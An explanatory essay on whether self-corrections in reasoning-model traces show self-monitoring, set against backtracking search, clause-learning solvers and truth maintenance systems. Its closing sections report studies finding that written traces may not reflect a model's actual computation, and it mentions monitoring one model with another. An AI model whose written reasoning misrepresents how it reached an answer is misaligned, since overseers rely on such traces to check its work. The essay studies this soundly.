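# Does recovering from errors count as self-monitoring? The challenge from backtracking search

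## The claim about reasoning models and the objection from search

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The text of that reasoning is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It often contains revisions, which are points where the model withdraws, corrects or abandons something it wrote earlier. Given the problem 17 × 24, a model might write:

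> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 17 × 24 = 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. 340 + 68 = 408, so the answer is 408.

Some researchers take revisions like this one as a sign that the model keeps track of its own thinking, which they count as a rudimentary kind of self-awareness. But much older software does something that looks similar. Search programs, which solve puzzles, timetables and logic problems by trying out choices, have detected dead ends and backed out of them since the 1960s. Hardly anyone thinks this makes a timetabling program aware of itself, so it is fair to ask why the model's "Wait" should count as a sign of self-awareness.

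### How a model comes to write "Wait"

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the terms after the bar are the text that precedes it. A sampling procedure picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. So once the model writes "398", that figure is part of the input for every later token. The model cannot erase it and can only revise it by adding more text, which also depends on the mistake.

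The model's parameters don't change while it writes. Apart from the text, only a cache of intermediate results carries over from one step to the next, and the model could recompute those from the same text. So a computation over the text so far made "Wait" probable after "398". The finished trace doesn't show what that computation was. Some internal process may have worked out that 17 × 4 is 68 and detected the conflict with 58. It may have detected only that a figure fitted badly with its surroundings. Or the model may have written "Wait" mostly because the word often follows a worked sum, and corrected the error only because it then redid the multiplication.

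Real traces are messier than the invented one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-known trace from an intermediate version of its model R1-Zero, which was working on the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and returns to the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers present this as a striking case of a model learning to rethink. But the algebra printed before the "Wait" is correct, and the second attempt starts with the same squaring step as the first. The researchers abbreviated the trace, so the lines they cut may contain an error, but the printed version does not show the model catching one.

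Self-reflective phrases by themselves are also weak evidence of self-monitoring. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) compared the responses of R1-Zero and the model DeepSeek trained it from on 500 mathematics questions. Both models produced such phrases, and R1-Zero produced them more often, but its responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

### From revision to self-awareness

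*DeepSeek-R1* lists self-reflection and verification among the patterns that emerged in training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the same behaviour more soberly, as the model reconsidering content it has already generated, often at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek reduced the anthropomorphic language in its own descriptions after comments from peer reviewers. One of those reviewers, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, still doubts that the tokens in a trace correspond to steps in the model's processing at all, as he says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

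In *AI Awareness*, a review of the field, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that current AI systems increasingly show rudimentary metacognitive monitoring (metacognition is, roughly, cognition about one's own cognition). They count the ability to evaluate and revise one's own cognitive operations as an instance of it. Other researchers infer a failure to monitor from a failure to correct. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that ordinary instruction-tuned models mostly failed to repair wrong steps even when the experimenters had located the error for them, although inserting expressions of uncertainty from outside did steer them away from faulty paths. The paper attributes this mainly to a failure of monitoring during the reasoning itself. *SOMA* (2026) observes that reasoning models often run into trouble without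 noticing, even when the symptoms are in their own text, and proposes using a second, faster model to monitor the first.

Part of this disagreement is about words. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature, found that researchers often use "metacognition" to mean simply reflecting on outputs and revising them, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. In that sense, reasoning models have metacognition because they revise. The more substantive claim is that their revisions are evidence of self-monitoring in a fuller sense, where the system tracks how its own processing is going and uses the result to guide it. There is disagreement about what this requires beyond revision.

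An influential reason to connect error recovery with self-awareness comes from neuroscience. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) separate two things that people call consciousness. One is the availability of information to the whole system, for report and for action. The other is self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about itself. They give error detection as "a particularly clear example" of self-monitoring. Just after answering, people sometimes realise they were wrong and change their minds, which looks a lot like the step from 398 to 408. Animal researchers had made a similar link earlier, when Smith, Shields and Washburn suggested in 2003 that work on whether animals monitor their own uncertainty could extend the study of animal self-awareness.

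The word "minimal" matters because philosophers usually ask for more. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *self consciousness* entry, a self-conscious subject is aware of itself *as* itself, so someone who looks at an old photograph of themselves without realising who is in it does not qualify. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on self-consciousness gives the example of Oedipus, who knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate long before he knew that he himself would. A model that corrects "17 × 4 = 58" has responded to a line that it wrote, but this does not settle whether it registers the line as its own. The Open Encyclopedia entry also allows that self-consciousness may come in degrees, and defenders of the claim about reasoning models need only a low one. Even that low degree need not involve anything the subject could report.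 Dehaene and colleagues cite typists who slow down after a typing error that they have not consciously noticed.

### Monitoring, control and metarepresentation

The standard vocabulary comes from *Metamemory* (1990), in which the psychologists Nelson and Narens divide cognition into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, where it updates that model. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object-level. A student learning vocabulary monitors when she judges how well she knows a word, and controls when she moves on to the next. Such judgments can be poor. In one of Nelson's experiments, people told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall later remembered only 49% of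 the items. A reasoning model that misses most of its mistakes could therefore still count as monitoring itself. When a model revises its work, however, we see only the control and have to infer the monitoring. Nelson and Narens rely heavily on people's own reports to infer monitoring, but they treat those reports as data to be explained, not as direct observations of the process. A model's written correction, such as "17 × 4 is 68, not 58", calls for the same caution.

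Metarepresentation is a stronger notion. It means a representation of a representation, such as a belief about one's own belief. "17 × 4 is 58" represents something about numbers, whereas "I was wrong to think that 17 × 4 is 58" represents a thought about numbers. A system can correct an error without metarepresentation. It might recompute the product, get 68 and carry on with the new figure, without ever representing 58 as a result it had reached and that might be wrong. The words "I made a mistake" are weak evidence of metarepresentation, because a model can write them, like any other words, because they are probable in that position. Philosophers disagree about whether self-monitoring requires metarepresentation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the two camps in its entry on metacognition. One requires an explicit judgment about one's own uncertainty. The other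 holds that a feeling of uncertainty can be enough, as it may be in animals and infants that have no concept of a mental state.

### The parity argument

A search program makes provisional choices one after another, for instance by writing digits into the empty cells of a sudoku. When it reaches a dead end, a set of choices that it cannot extend to a solution, it backtracks by returning to an earlier choice point and trying an alternative.

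Researchers have since applied the word "backtracking" to language models too. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores the models' traces for "backtracking" and for uncertainty marking, purely as features of the text. It is better to reserve "backtracking" for search programs and to speak of revisions in reasoning models, because the question is whether the two are alike.

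1. Search programs detect dead ends and retreat from them.
2. Detecting dead ends and retreating from them is not self-monitoring.
3. The revisions in reasoning traces are relevantly similar to these retreats.
4. So the revisions do not show that reasoning models monitor themselves.

The first premise is a fact about software. The second rests mostly on the idea that we can explain everything a sudoku solver does without mentioning any view it has of itself. A programmer wrote a test and an instruction for what to do when the test fails. In the third premise, "relevantly similar" means similar in whatever respects might make the behaviour evidence of self-monitoring. The premise doesn't require a language model to work like a sudoku solver internally.

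Arguments of this form are common in the study of consciousness and metacognition. When Dehaene and colleagues proposed their two kinds of consciousness, Olivia Carter, Ned Block, Christof Koch and four others replied in a letter to *Science* that many existing AI systems already have metacognitive capacities such as confidence estimates. If such processes strongly indicated consciousness, they wrote, "we would have to admit that some machines are already conscious". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel raised a related worry in 2014, that if unconscious predictive processes can count as metacognitive, it is hard to see why keeping one's balance should not.

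The parity argument has force because the usual tests for self-monitoring don't separate reasoning models from backtracking search programs. Li and colleagues deny that a subsystem that supervises a self-driving car and reports errors is truly reflective, because it cannot alter the primary process in light of an internal evaluation. A backtracking program does change course after an internal evaluation. A backtracking sudoku solver also has the two-way communication in Nelson and Narens's telephone handset analogy. News of a failure travels from the part that checks choices to the part that decides what to try next, and a command to undo a choice travels back. The solver therefore qualifies if two-way communication is enough, but Nelson and Narens also require a model of the object-level, and it is debatable whether a bare record of choices is such a model. Anyone who wants to credit the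 reasoning model but not the search program needs a stricter test that the reasoning model still passes.

### The available replies

One can accept the conclusion that revisions are no evidence of self-monitoring. Anyone who suspects that reasoning models monitor themselves would then need other evidence, such as their internal activations or what happens when an experimenter alters their text. Accepting the conclusion gives up less than it seems to, but it does mean that we can't infer self-monitoring just from a model writing "Wait".

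A bolder reply is to deny the second premise and say that search programs do monitor themselves, a little. This view has some precedent. In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram analysed the control of behaviour in terms of feedback loops that test the current state against a goal, operate on the difference and test again, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces Nelson and Narens's framework back to that work. A graded notion of awareness makes the reply even easier to accept. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) counts a system as aware to the extent that it can take in information, keep it and use it to pursue a goal, with no implication of consciousness, and a sudoku solver can plainly do some of that. But this reply makes the claim about reasoning models much less interesting, because "Wait" would then show only an ability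 that software already had in the 1960s.

Dehaene and colleagues take a middle position. They too think that a few programs have a form of self-monitoring, but they pick out programs that compute with probabilities and so keep track of how likely they are to be correct. On their account, a fully self-monitoring machine would keep a list of its own subprograms, with estimates of how likely each is to succeed at various tasks, and would continually revise those estimates. A bare backtracking program does none of this, and it is not obvious that a reasoning model does.

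The remaining option is to deny the third premise by naming a difference between reasoning models and backtracking solvers that bears on self-monitoring. It isn't enough, for instance, that a reasoning model writes in English that it is changing course, because a programmer could make a sudoku solver print "Wait, that's wrong" at every dead end by adding one line of code.

Three proposed differences between a sudoku solver and a reasoning model deserve more serious attention. The most natural is flexibility. The solver retreats under conditions that its programmer fixed in advance, while a reasoning model may revise a sum, a misreading of the question or an entire plan. The second is the trigger, the condition inside the system that sets off the retreat. Nobody wrote a rule telling R1-Zero when to write "Wait". DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning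 in the required format, and its tendency to revise grew during training. The third is fallibility. The solver undoes choices that were provisional from the start, and nothing in it allows for errors in its own checking. The line "17 × 4 = 58" was a mistake in the working, and a system that corrects such a line might be tracking the fact that its own steps can be wrong.

### The argument's target

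The parity argument concerns an inference from behaviour and does not prove that reasoning models lack self-monitoring. If a system can retreat from trouble without monitoring itself, then we can't tell from the retreat alone whether a given system monitors itself. Similarly, a fever is poor evidence of malaria where influenza is common, but a patient with a fever may still have malaria. The third premise doesn't change this, because two systems can be alike in all the behaviour an observer has to go on and still differ in how they produce it.

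A stronger objection targets the capacity itself. Liu and colleagues describe the view that language models have no real metacognition because they only generate one token after another, and that any appearance of it is a by-product of patterns in their training data. The parity argument doesn't depend on this view. Someone could reject it because generating tokens one at a time is compatible with many kinds of internal processing, and still conclude that a model's revisions prove nothing about whether it has metacognition.

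A similar dispute arose in research on animals. Monkeys and other animals decline difficult trials that they are likely to fail, and some psychologists took this as a sign that the animals monitor their own uncertainty. Computer simulations then produced the same pattern through simple learning about rewards, which weakened that evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that more researchers came to think some animals have a basic form of metacognition after experimenters designed tests that separated the animal's main task from its decision to decline, and neuroscientists recorded neurons whose firing tracked confidence independently of recent rewards.

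More direct tests of reasoning models have so far given less encouraging results. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), researchers altered models' traces and tested whether the models could detect the changes. The models did so with only modest accuracy, and only when the researchers had warned them that someone might have changed the text. They also did no better on their own traces than on those of other models, as one would expect if a reasoning model treats its own earlier text much like text from any other source.

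## How search programs detect dead ends and retreat

The parity argument does not distinguish between kinds of search program, and people usually have in mind the simplest kind, which undoes its latest choice and tries the next option. Since the 1970s, researchers have also built programs that identify which choices led to a failure, add a rule to avoid repeating it, and record a reason for every conclusion they currently accept. A reasoning model may differ clearly from the simple program but much less clearly from the more elaborate ones, so the argument depends on which kind the model is compared with.

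### Depth-first search on four queens

The four queens puzzle asks for a way to place four queens on a 4 × 4 chessboard so that no queen attacks another along a row, column or diagonal. Each row must hold exactly one queen, so a program only has to find the columns. This makes the puzzle a constraint satisfaction problem, which van Beek (2006), in *Backtracking Search Algorithms*, defines by its variables (here the four rows), the possible values of each variable (columns 1 to 4) and the constraints on which values can go together. If the queens in rows i and j stand in columns cᵢ and cⱼ, the constraint between them is

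cᵢ ≠ cⱼ and |cᵢ − cⱼ| ≠ |i − j|

The first part rules out a shared column and the second a shared diagonal.

There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to put one queen in each row. Depth-first search avoids trying most of them. It fills the rows from the top, puts each queen in the first column that satisfies the constraints with the queens above, and goes back a row when no column is left. In the run below, "1, 3" means a queen in column 1 of the first row and another in column 3 of the second.

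| Queens on the board | Tests in the next row | Step |
|---|---|---|
| none | column 1 passes | add 1 |
| 1 | columns 1 and 2 fail, 3 passes | add 3 |
| 1, 3 | all four columns fail | remove 3 |
| 1 | column 4 passes | add 4 |
| 1, 4 | column 1 fails, 2 passes | add 2 |
| 1, 4, 2 | all four columns fail | remove 2 |
| 1, 4 | columns 3 and 4 fail | remove 4 |
| 1 | no column left to test | remove 1 |
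| none | column 2 passes | add 2 |
| 2 | columns 1, 2 and 3 fail, 4 passes | add 4 |
| 2, 4 | column 1 passes | add 1 |
| 2, 4, 1 | columns 1 and 2 fail, 3 passes | add 3: solution 2, 4, 1, 3 |

The program tests 26 squares in all but stores only a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. The stack holds the column chosen in each filled row. Because the program tries the columns in order, the stack also determines which ones remain: if the last entry is 3, only column 4 is left in that row. Each test compares a candidate square with the queens already on the board. The program retreats only when the current row has no untested column left. It then deletes the last entry, which belongs to the previous row, and resumes that row at the next column. It keeps no record of the failure except that, after removing the 3 from "1, 3", it tries column 4 next.

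A program can be in a dead end long before it detects one. The puzzle has no solution with a queen in column 1 of the first row, so the program was in a dead end from its first placement, but it needed another 16 tests to establish this by running out of alternatives. The same exhaustive search can prove that a puzzle has no solution, provided that the program's tests are correct. With three queens on a 3 × 3 board, for example, the program eventually runs out of columns to try in the first row.

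How soon a program detects a dead end depends on what it tests and when. *Lecture 04 on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gao, 2021) describes a cruder version that places all four queens before it tests anything. If it also puts one queen in each row and tries the columns in order, it reaches 2, 4, 1, 3 as its 115th full board. Other programs look ahead by using constraint propagation, which strikes out squares that can no longer belong to a solution after each placement. Maintaining arc consistency, the variant that van Beek considers most important in practice, strikes out any square that conflicts with every remaining square in some other row, and repeats this until nothing changes.

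On four queens, this finds the first dead end at once. A queen in column 1 of the first row leaves columns 3 and 4 open in the second row, 2 and 4 in the third, and 2 and 3 in the fourth. Column 3 in the second row conflicts with both open squares in the third, so the program strikes it out. Only column 4 then remains in the second row, which rules out column 4 in the third and leaves column 2 there. But column 2 in the third row conflicts with both open squares in the fourth. The fourth row now has no squares left, so the program withdraws its first queen without having placed a second. A retreat therefore doesn't have to follow a failed attempt. A program that could strike out every hopeless square in advance would never need to backtrack, but van Beek points out that finding all those squares is at least as hard as solving the problem.

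### Finding the choices behind a failure

Plain backtracking always undoes the latest choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the failure. Backjumping returns to the latest choice that contributed to the failure. Van Beek illustrates this with six queens on a 6 × 6 board, which the program fills column by column. The queens in the first five columns are in rows 2, 5, 3, 1 and 4, and together they attack every square in the sixth column. For each square in that column, the program records one queen that attacks it. The list contains the queens in columns 1, 2, 3 and 5. Such a list is a nogood, a set of choices that no solution contains.

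The fourth queen is not on the list. The program first moves the fifth queen, since that was the latest choice, and finds that its other squares fail too. Combining the records of these failures leaves only the first three queens in the nogood, so the program jumps straight back to the third column and skips the untried squares in the fourth. Plain backtracking would have tried those squares too, without success.

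Backjumping finds a set of choices that rules out success, but calling that set the cause of the failure slightly overstates the result, because which set it finds depends partly on the order of its checks. The queens in columns 2 and 4 both attack the square in row 1 of column 6. The program lists the queen in column 2 because it happens to check that one first. If it had listed the queen in column 4 for that square, column 4 would have entered the record and there would have been no jump. The nogood can also include more choices than it needs. No solution to six queens has a queen in row 5 of column 2, so that choice alone guaranteed failure, but the program's record includes two others as well.

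### Learning a new constraint from a conflict

A backjumping program can use a nogood to decide how far to retreat and then throw it away. Modern solvers for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, keep it. A SAT problem asks for a value, true or false, for each variable in a formula so that the whole formula comes out true. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one entry in each clause has to hold. Take these four, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

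- A: ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄
- B: ¬x₄ ∨ x₅
- C: ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅
- D: x₂ ∨ x₆

The standard method is conflict-driven clause learning, which dates from the mid-1990s. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) describes it in detail. The solver alternates between decisions and unit propagation. To make a decision, it picks a variable and gives it a value, which opens a new level. It then performs unit propagation by looking for clauses in which every entry but one is already false, so the last entry must be true. For each value it deduces, the solver stores the clause that forced the value and the level at which this happened.

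Suppose the solver makes x₁ true at level 1. No clause forces anything yet. At level 2 it makes x₂ true, which satisfies clause D and has no other effect. At level 3 it makes x₃ true. Clause A then forces x₄ to be true, which leads clause B to force x₅ to be true. All three entries in clause C are now false, so the solver has a conflict.

It analyses the conflict by working backwards. Clause C failed partly because x₅ is true, and the stored record gives clause B as the reason for x₅. The solver combines the two clauses by resolution, a rule of logic that takes two clauses containing the same variable with opposite signs, merges them and drops that variable:

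(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅) and (¬x₄ ∨ x₅) together give (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄)

The solver stops there because only one entry in the new clause, ¬x₄, belongs to level 3. Every chain of deductions from the decision on x₃ to the conflict runs through x₄, which makes x₄ a "unique implication point". Stopping at the unique implication point nearest the conflict allows the longest jump.

The result, ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄, is the learned clause, which means that x₁ and x₄ cannot both be true. The solver adds it to the formula and goes back to the highest level among the clause's entries other than ¬x₄. Here that is level 1, where it set x₁. This erases x₅, x₄, x₃ and also x₂, which was irrelevant to the conflict. With x₁ still true, the learned clause forces x₄ to be false, and clause A then forces x₃ to be false. Only clause D remains to be satisfied, and the solver can do that by making x₂ true again. Some solvers store the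 last value of each erased variable and reuse it, so a long jump loses less work.

The learned clause contains x₄, which the solver never chose, but not x₃, the latest decision. One more resolution step, with clause A, would have produced ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃, which contains only decision variables. That clause is also correct, but it excludes only the combination the solver had just tried. The learned clause excludes x₄ whenever x₁ is true, however x₄ comes to be true. Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the success of these solvers mainly to this ability to learn small clauses, many of which have little to do with the decisions made.

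Plain backtracking would have responded to the same conflict by making x₃ false and leaving x₁ and x₂ unchanged. This formula has a solution with those values. But if the program next tries x₄ as true, it runs into the conflict between clauses B and C again, because it kept no record of the first time.

The waste grows if we add the clauses x₃ ∨ x₇ and x₃ ∨ ¬x₇, which cannot both be satisfied when x₃ is false. Plain backtracking then fails with x₃ true and again with x₃ false. It returns to x₂, makes it false, and repeats both failures, although x₂ affects neither. With twenty irrelevant variables between x₁ and x₃ instead of one, it could repeat each failure more than a million times. A clause-learning solver that chooses x₁ first each time rules out x₁ being true after two further conflicts and never needs to try x₂ as false.

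Every learned clause follows logically from the original formula, so adding it cannot remove a solution. If the formula has no solution, the learned clauses together form a proof of this. The solver does not check its own code, but a separate program can check the proof to confirm that the solver worked correctly.

In the worst case, the number of learned clauses grows exponentially with the number of variables, so solvers regularly delete clauses, especially long ones and ones that have played little part in recent conflicts. Past conflicts also influence where the solver searches next. In a widely used scheme from the solver Chaff, each variable and each negated variable has a counter that goes up when it appears in a newly learned clause, and the solver uses these counters to pick its next decision.

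### Restarts and abandoned plans

A solver can also retreat without reaching a dead end. In a restart, it drops all its current decisions and begins again, usually with some randomness in the order of variables or values. The trigger is typically a count, such as the number of backtracks since the last restart. Restarting can save time because the running time of backtracking programs varies enormously with small changes in the order of choices. One unlucky early choice can leave the program searching a huge region that contains no solution.

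Van Beek gives a condition for when restarts help, on the assumption that successive runs are independent and follow the same distribution. If T is the number of steps that a run takes, restarting after t steps beats letting the run finish exactly when

E[T] < E[T − t | T > t]

The left side is the average length of a fresh run. The right side is the average number of steps remaining in a run that has not finished after t steps. Suppose that nine runs in ten finish after 10 steps and the tenth takes 10,000. A fresh run then takes 1,009 steps on average, whereas a run still going after 10 steps has 9,990 remaining. Restarting every 10 steps reduces the average total to about 11.

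Nobody knows these probabilities in advance for a real problem, so solvers restart on a schedule. One schedule multiplies a fixed number of steps by 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which mixes many short runs with occasional longer ones. In theory, it is close to the best a solver can do without knowing the running times. Van Beek cites reports that it grows too slowly in practice, but Marques-Silva and colleagues cite a later comparison of clause-learning solvers on industrial problems in which it performed best. Clause-learning solvers lose less work when they restart because they keep their learned clauses when they drop their decisions. Other solvers learn or predict when a restart will help.

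Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the counters that rank the variables as "the solver's current state of belief" about the best order of decisions, though "belief" is a loose word for a table of numbers. Decisions made early, when the counters held little information, prevent the solver from following the current ranking, and a restart removes them. A count of backtracks triggers the restart, so the trigger concerns the search itself. The count doesn't show which choice was wrong, or whether any was, and the solver may be abandoning a region that contains a solution. If self-monitoring requires only tracking one's own processing and acting on the result, using the backtrack count to trigger restarts comes close.

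Planners retreat much as the queens program does, but their provisional choices are actions. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. For example, a robot in a corridor might have to deliver a parcel to an office whose door locks behind anyone who enters. A planner that first tries "enter the office" computes the resulting situation, in which the robot is inside, the parcel is outside and no action is available. It removes that step, goes back to the predicted situation in the corridor and tries "pick up the parcel" instead. The robot does not move during this search. Checking a plan while a robot carries it out raises other problems.

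Scheduling programs can make the same kind of provisional commitment about order. In van Beek's example, two jobs need the same machine, and the program has to decide which goes first. It starts with one order, written as x₁ + d₁ ≤ x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the jobs' starting times and d₁ is the duration of the first job. It then orders other pairs the same way until it has ordered all the jobs or reaches a dead end. At a dead end, plain backtracking withdraws the latest ordering and tries the reverse.

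A program can also repair a partial plan instead of throwing it away. Sussman (1977), in *Electrical Design*, proposed that a program should solve problems by debugging plans that are almost right, because he thought creating and removing bugs was an unavoidable part of solving a complex problem. A program can only repair a plan if it can find the faulty part, so Sussman wanted every result in the analysis to have a justification listing the exact assumptions behind it.

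### Recording the reason for each belief

Sussman had already helped build a program with such justifications. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes EL, a set of rules that deduces the behaviour of electrical circuits. For every fact it deduces, the system records the rule and the earlier facts that produced it. Users can read these records to see how the system reached a result, and when an analysis fails, the system uses them to reduce the number of combinations it has to search. Stallman and Sussman called this dependency-directed backtracking, and according to van Beek it was the first proposal for jumping back past irrelevant choices. The idea of a nogood also comes from their work.

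For example, a program that analyzes circuits may have to assume that a particular diode conducts or that it blocks. A diode lets current through in only one direction. Suppose the program assumes that diode 1 conducts, diode 2 blocks and diode 3 conducts, and then deduces that the current through diode 1 flows backwards, which is impossible. It follows its records back from this result, through the intermediate voltages and currents, to the assumptions that produced it. If these are the ones about diodes 1 and 2, it records that they cannot both be true and changes one of them. It does not need to change the assumption about diode 3, or anything it deduced from that assumption alone.

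Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, turned this kind of record-keeping into a general component that other programs could use. A belief here is a statement that the program currently treats as true. The truth maintenance system stores the justifications for these beliefs and uses them to work out which beliefs still have support. A belief can rest on other beliefs. It can also rest on the *absence* of a belief, which lets the program make assumptions and withdraw them later.

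For instance, a program might assume that a shop is open because it has no belief that today is a holiday, and conclude that it can schedule a delivery there. If someone enters that today is a holiday, the belief that the shop is open loses its support, and the system re-examines every belief that depended on it. It drops the conclusion about the delivery unless that conclusion has a second justification, such as a caretaker who is there every day. Beliefs about other shops stay as they were. A depth-first program would have had to undo everything it had concluded since making the assumption, related or not.

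When the system finds a contradiction, it uses the same records to locate the assumptions responsible. It then records that these assumptions together imply the contradiction. This conditional doesn't depend on the assumptions being true, so it remains valid after the system drops one of them, and the system can use it to avoid the same failure later. The learned clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ is similarly useful because it holds whatever values the solver currently gives to x₁ and x₄.

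Doyle presented this work as progress towards programs that can "understand and reason about" how they themselves reason. In *An Assumption Based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) says more plainly that the first function of truth maintenance is to act as a cache, storing past results so that the program doesn't repeat an inference or run into a known contradiction again. Van Beek similarly compares recording nogoods to caching. Doyle's description is compatible with de Kleer's, because the cached records are literally about the system's own inferences. "This belief rests on those two", for example, is a statement about beliefs. But the system only needs to store links between entries and follow them when something changes, and we can explain how it does that without saying that it understands its reasoning.

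### What search programs register about their own search

These programs register increasingly detailed information about how a search has gone.

| What the program registers | What it stores | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| that a branch failed | only its new position in the search | depth-first search |
| which choices caused the failure | a set of choices that no solution contains | backjumping |
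| what to avoid in future | a new constraint that it applies from then on | clause learning |
| why it holds each belief | a justification for each belief | truth maintenance |

The boundaries are not sharp. A clause-learning solver, too, stores a reason for each value it deduces during search, though it discards the reason when it erases the value. The counter that triggers a restart does not fit in the table, because it measures the effort of the search and records nothing about any particular choice.

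The parity argument is strongest when it compares reasoning models with truth maintenance systems. Such a system can trace a contradiction to particular assumptions, withdraw one of them, keep whatever did not depend on it and block the same combination in future. A defender of reasoning models can easily distinguish them from a depth-first sudoku solver, because a model that wrote "17 × 4 is 68, not 58" identified the faulty step, corrected it and kept the rest of its working, whereas the solver merely moved on to the next digit. This difference does not distinguish the model from a truth maintenance system. The system also stores each justification as part of making the inference, so its records can supply material for an explanation and show what the conclusion actually rested on. In this respect it does better than the model, whose written correction may not reflect the computation that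 produced it.

Almost everyone will agree that a sudoku solver doesn't monitor itself when it deletes the last digit on its stack. This is less obvious for a truth maintenance system, which keeps track of what its conclusions depend on and revises them accordingly. In Nelson and Narens's terms, a network of justifications is a much better candidate for a model of the object-level than a list of columns. So although truth maintenance is the stronger comparison, anyone who builds the parity argument on it has to argue for the second premise, that detecting dead ends and retreating from them is not self-monitoring, rather than treat it as obvious.

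## The two views that treat search programs and reasoning models alike

The parity argument concludes only that a model's revisions don't show that it monitors itself. People who think search programs and reasoning models are alike in this respect can make a stronger claim. Sceptics hold that neither kind of system monitors itself, while people with a more permissive view hold that both do, in a thin sense that implies nothing about consciousness. The two camps can agree on every step a clause-learning solver takes and still disagree about whether any of those steps is self-monitoring.

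### Why neither system might monitor itself

We can explain why the four queens program backtracks each time by describing the board, the constraints and the order in which it tries the squares. None of these represents the program itself or how well it is doing.

A sceptic can explain a model's correction of 58 to 68 in the same way, as a response to a conflict between two numbers. The model doesn't have to treat the slip as a sign that its arithmetic is unreliable.

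In *Comparative Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers and his co-author Williams (2019) make a parallel argument about animals. They distinguish processes that are "above" others, meaning they control them, from processes that are "about" others, meaning they represent them. Attention controls perception without representing it. The brain also checks sights and memories outside the focus of attention and brings forward any that seem relevant. This is a kind of monitoring, but it tracks what the sights and memories are of, such as a moving shape in the grass, without representing them as sights and memories.

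Carruthers and Williams's main example is the research on monkeys that decline difficult trials. In a typical experiment, a macaque has to pick the longer of two lines. A correct choice earns a reward and a wrong one leads to a dull wait. A third option skips straight to the next trial, and most macaques use it more as the lines become harder to tell apart. Carruthers and Williams accept that the monkeys are making flexible decisions rather than showing simple conditioning, but suggest that the decisions are about risk. On this account, an uncertain monkey imagines each action, expects that neither answer is likely to earn a reward, and finds skipping more attractive, but it need not represent its own uncertainty.

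Capuchin monkeys provide some support for this. When they had two answers, and a guess would succeed half the time, they did not use the skip option sensibly. They began to do so when experimenters gave them six answers, which cut the success rate of guessing to below 20%. We would expect this if capuchins simply tolerate more risk than macaques, but it is harder to explain if they cannot notice their own uncertainty at all.

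Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, treats memory tests similarly. A person who says she took the test whenever she could remember the picture may have been following the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where a memory image supplied X. That rule is about the screen and not about memory, much as the queens program's rule is about squares and not about searching.

The argument is less secure for reasoning traces. In the experiments, the monkey responds to lines on a screen, whereas a model that corrects its working responds to something it wrote. Carruthers and Williams allow that a creature can represent a thing without recognising what it is. If a shadowy shape is a bear, someone who thinks the shape might be dangerous is thinking about a bear. By that standard, a model that registers the line "17 × 4 = 58" as wrong might represent one of its own reasoning steps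 without representing it as its own. The sceptic has to reply that the model registers only the claim about numbers. That is plausible if the model just redoes the multiplication, but we would need to look inside the model to know whether it does.

### What traces reveal about the process behind them

Kambhampati, the reviewer who doubted that the tokens in a trace correspond to steps in a model's processing, has since explained why. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop treating such text as thought. They write that when a person says "aha", the word may mark a sudden change in her internal state, whereas a model that has just produced "aha" differs from the same model a moment earlier only in having one more token in its context.

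This argument is right about what carries over from one token to the next, but the computation that made "aha" probable might still have detected an error. So the argument counts against a lasting private realisation, which the claim about reasoning models doesn't require.

Their experimental evidence is more relevant to the comparison with search. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a search program called A\* solving it, and the path. A\* keeps one list of places still to explore and another of places it has dealt with. Because its rules are exact, the researchers could check whether the trained models' logs were valid. The validity of a log was only loosely correlated with the correctness of the path, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

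They then trained other models on mazes paired with logs swapped in from different mazes. These models found correct paths as often as before, or more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs. On open grids without walls, where A\* needs almost no search, a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long logs, and in many cases reached the length limit. So, at least for the models trained on swapped logs, the text looked like a search record but did not record how the model found its answer.

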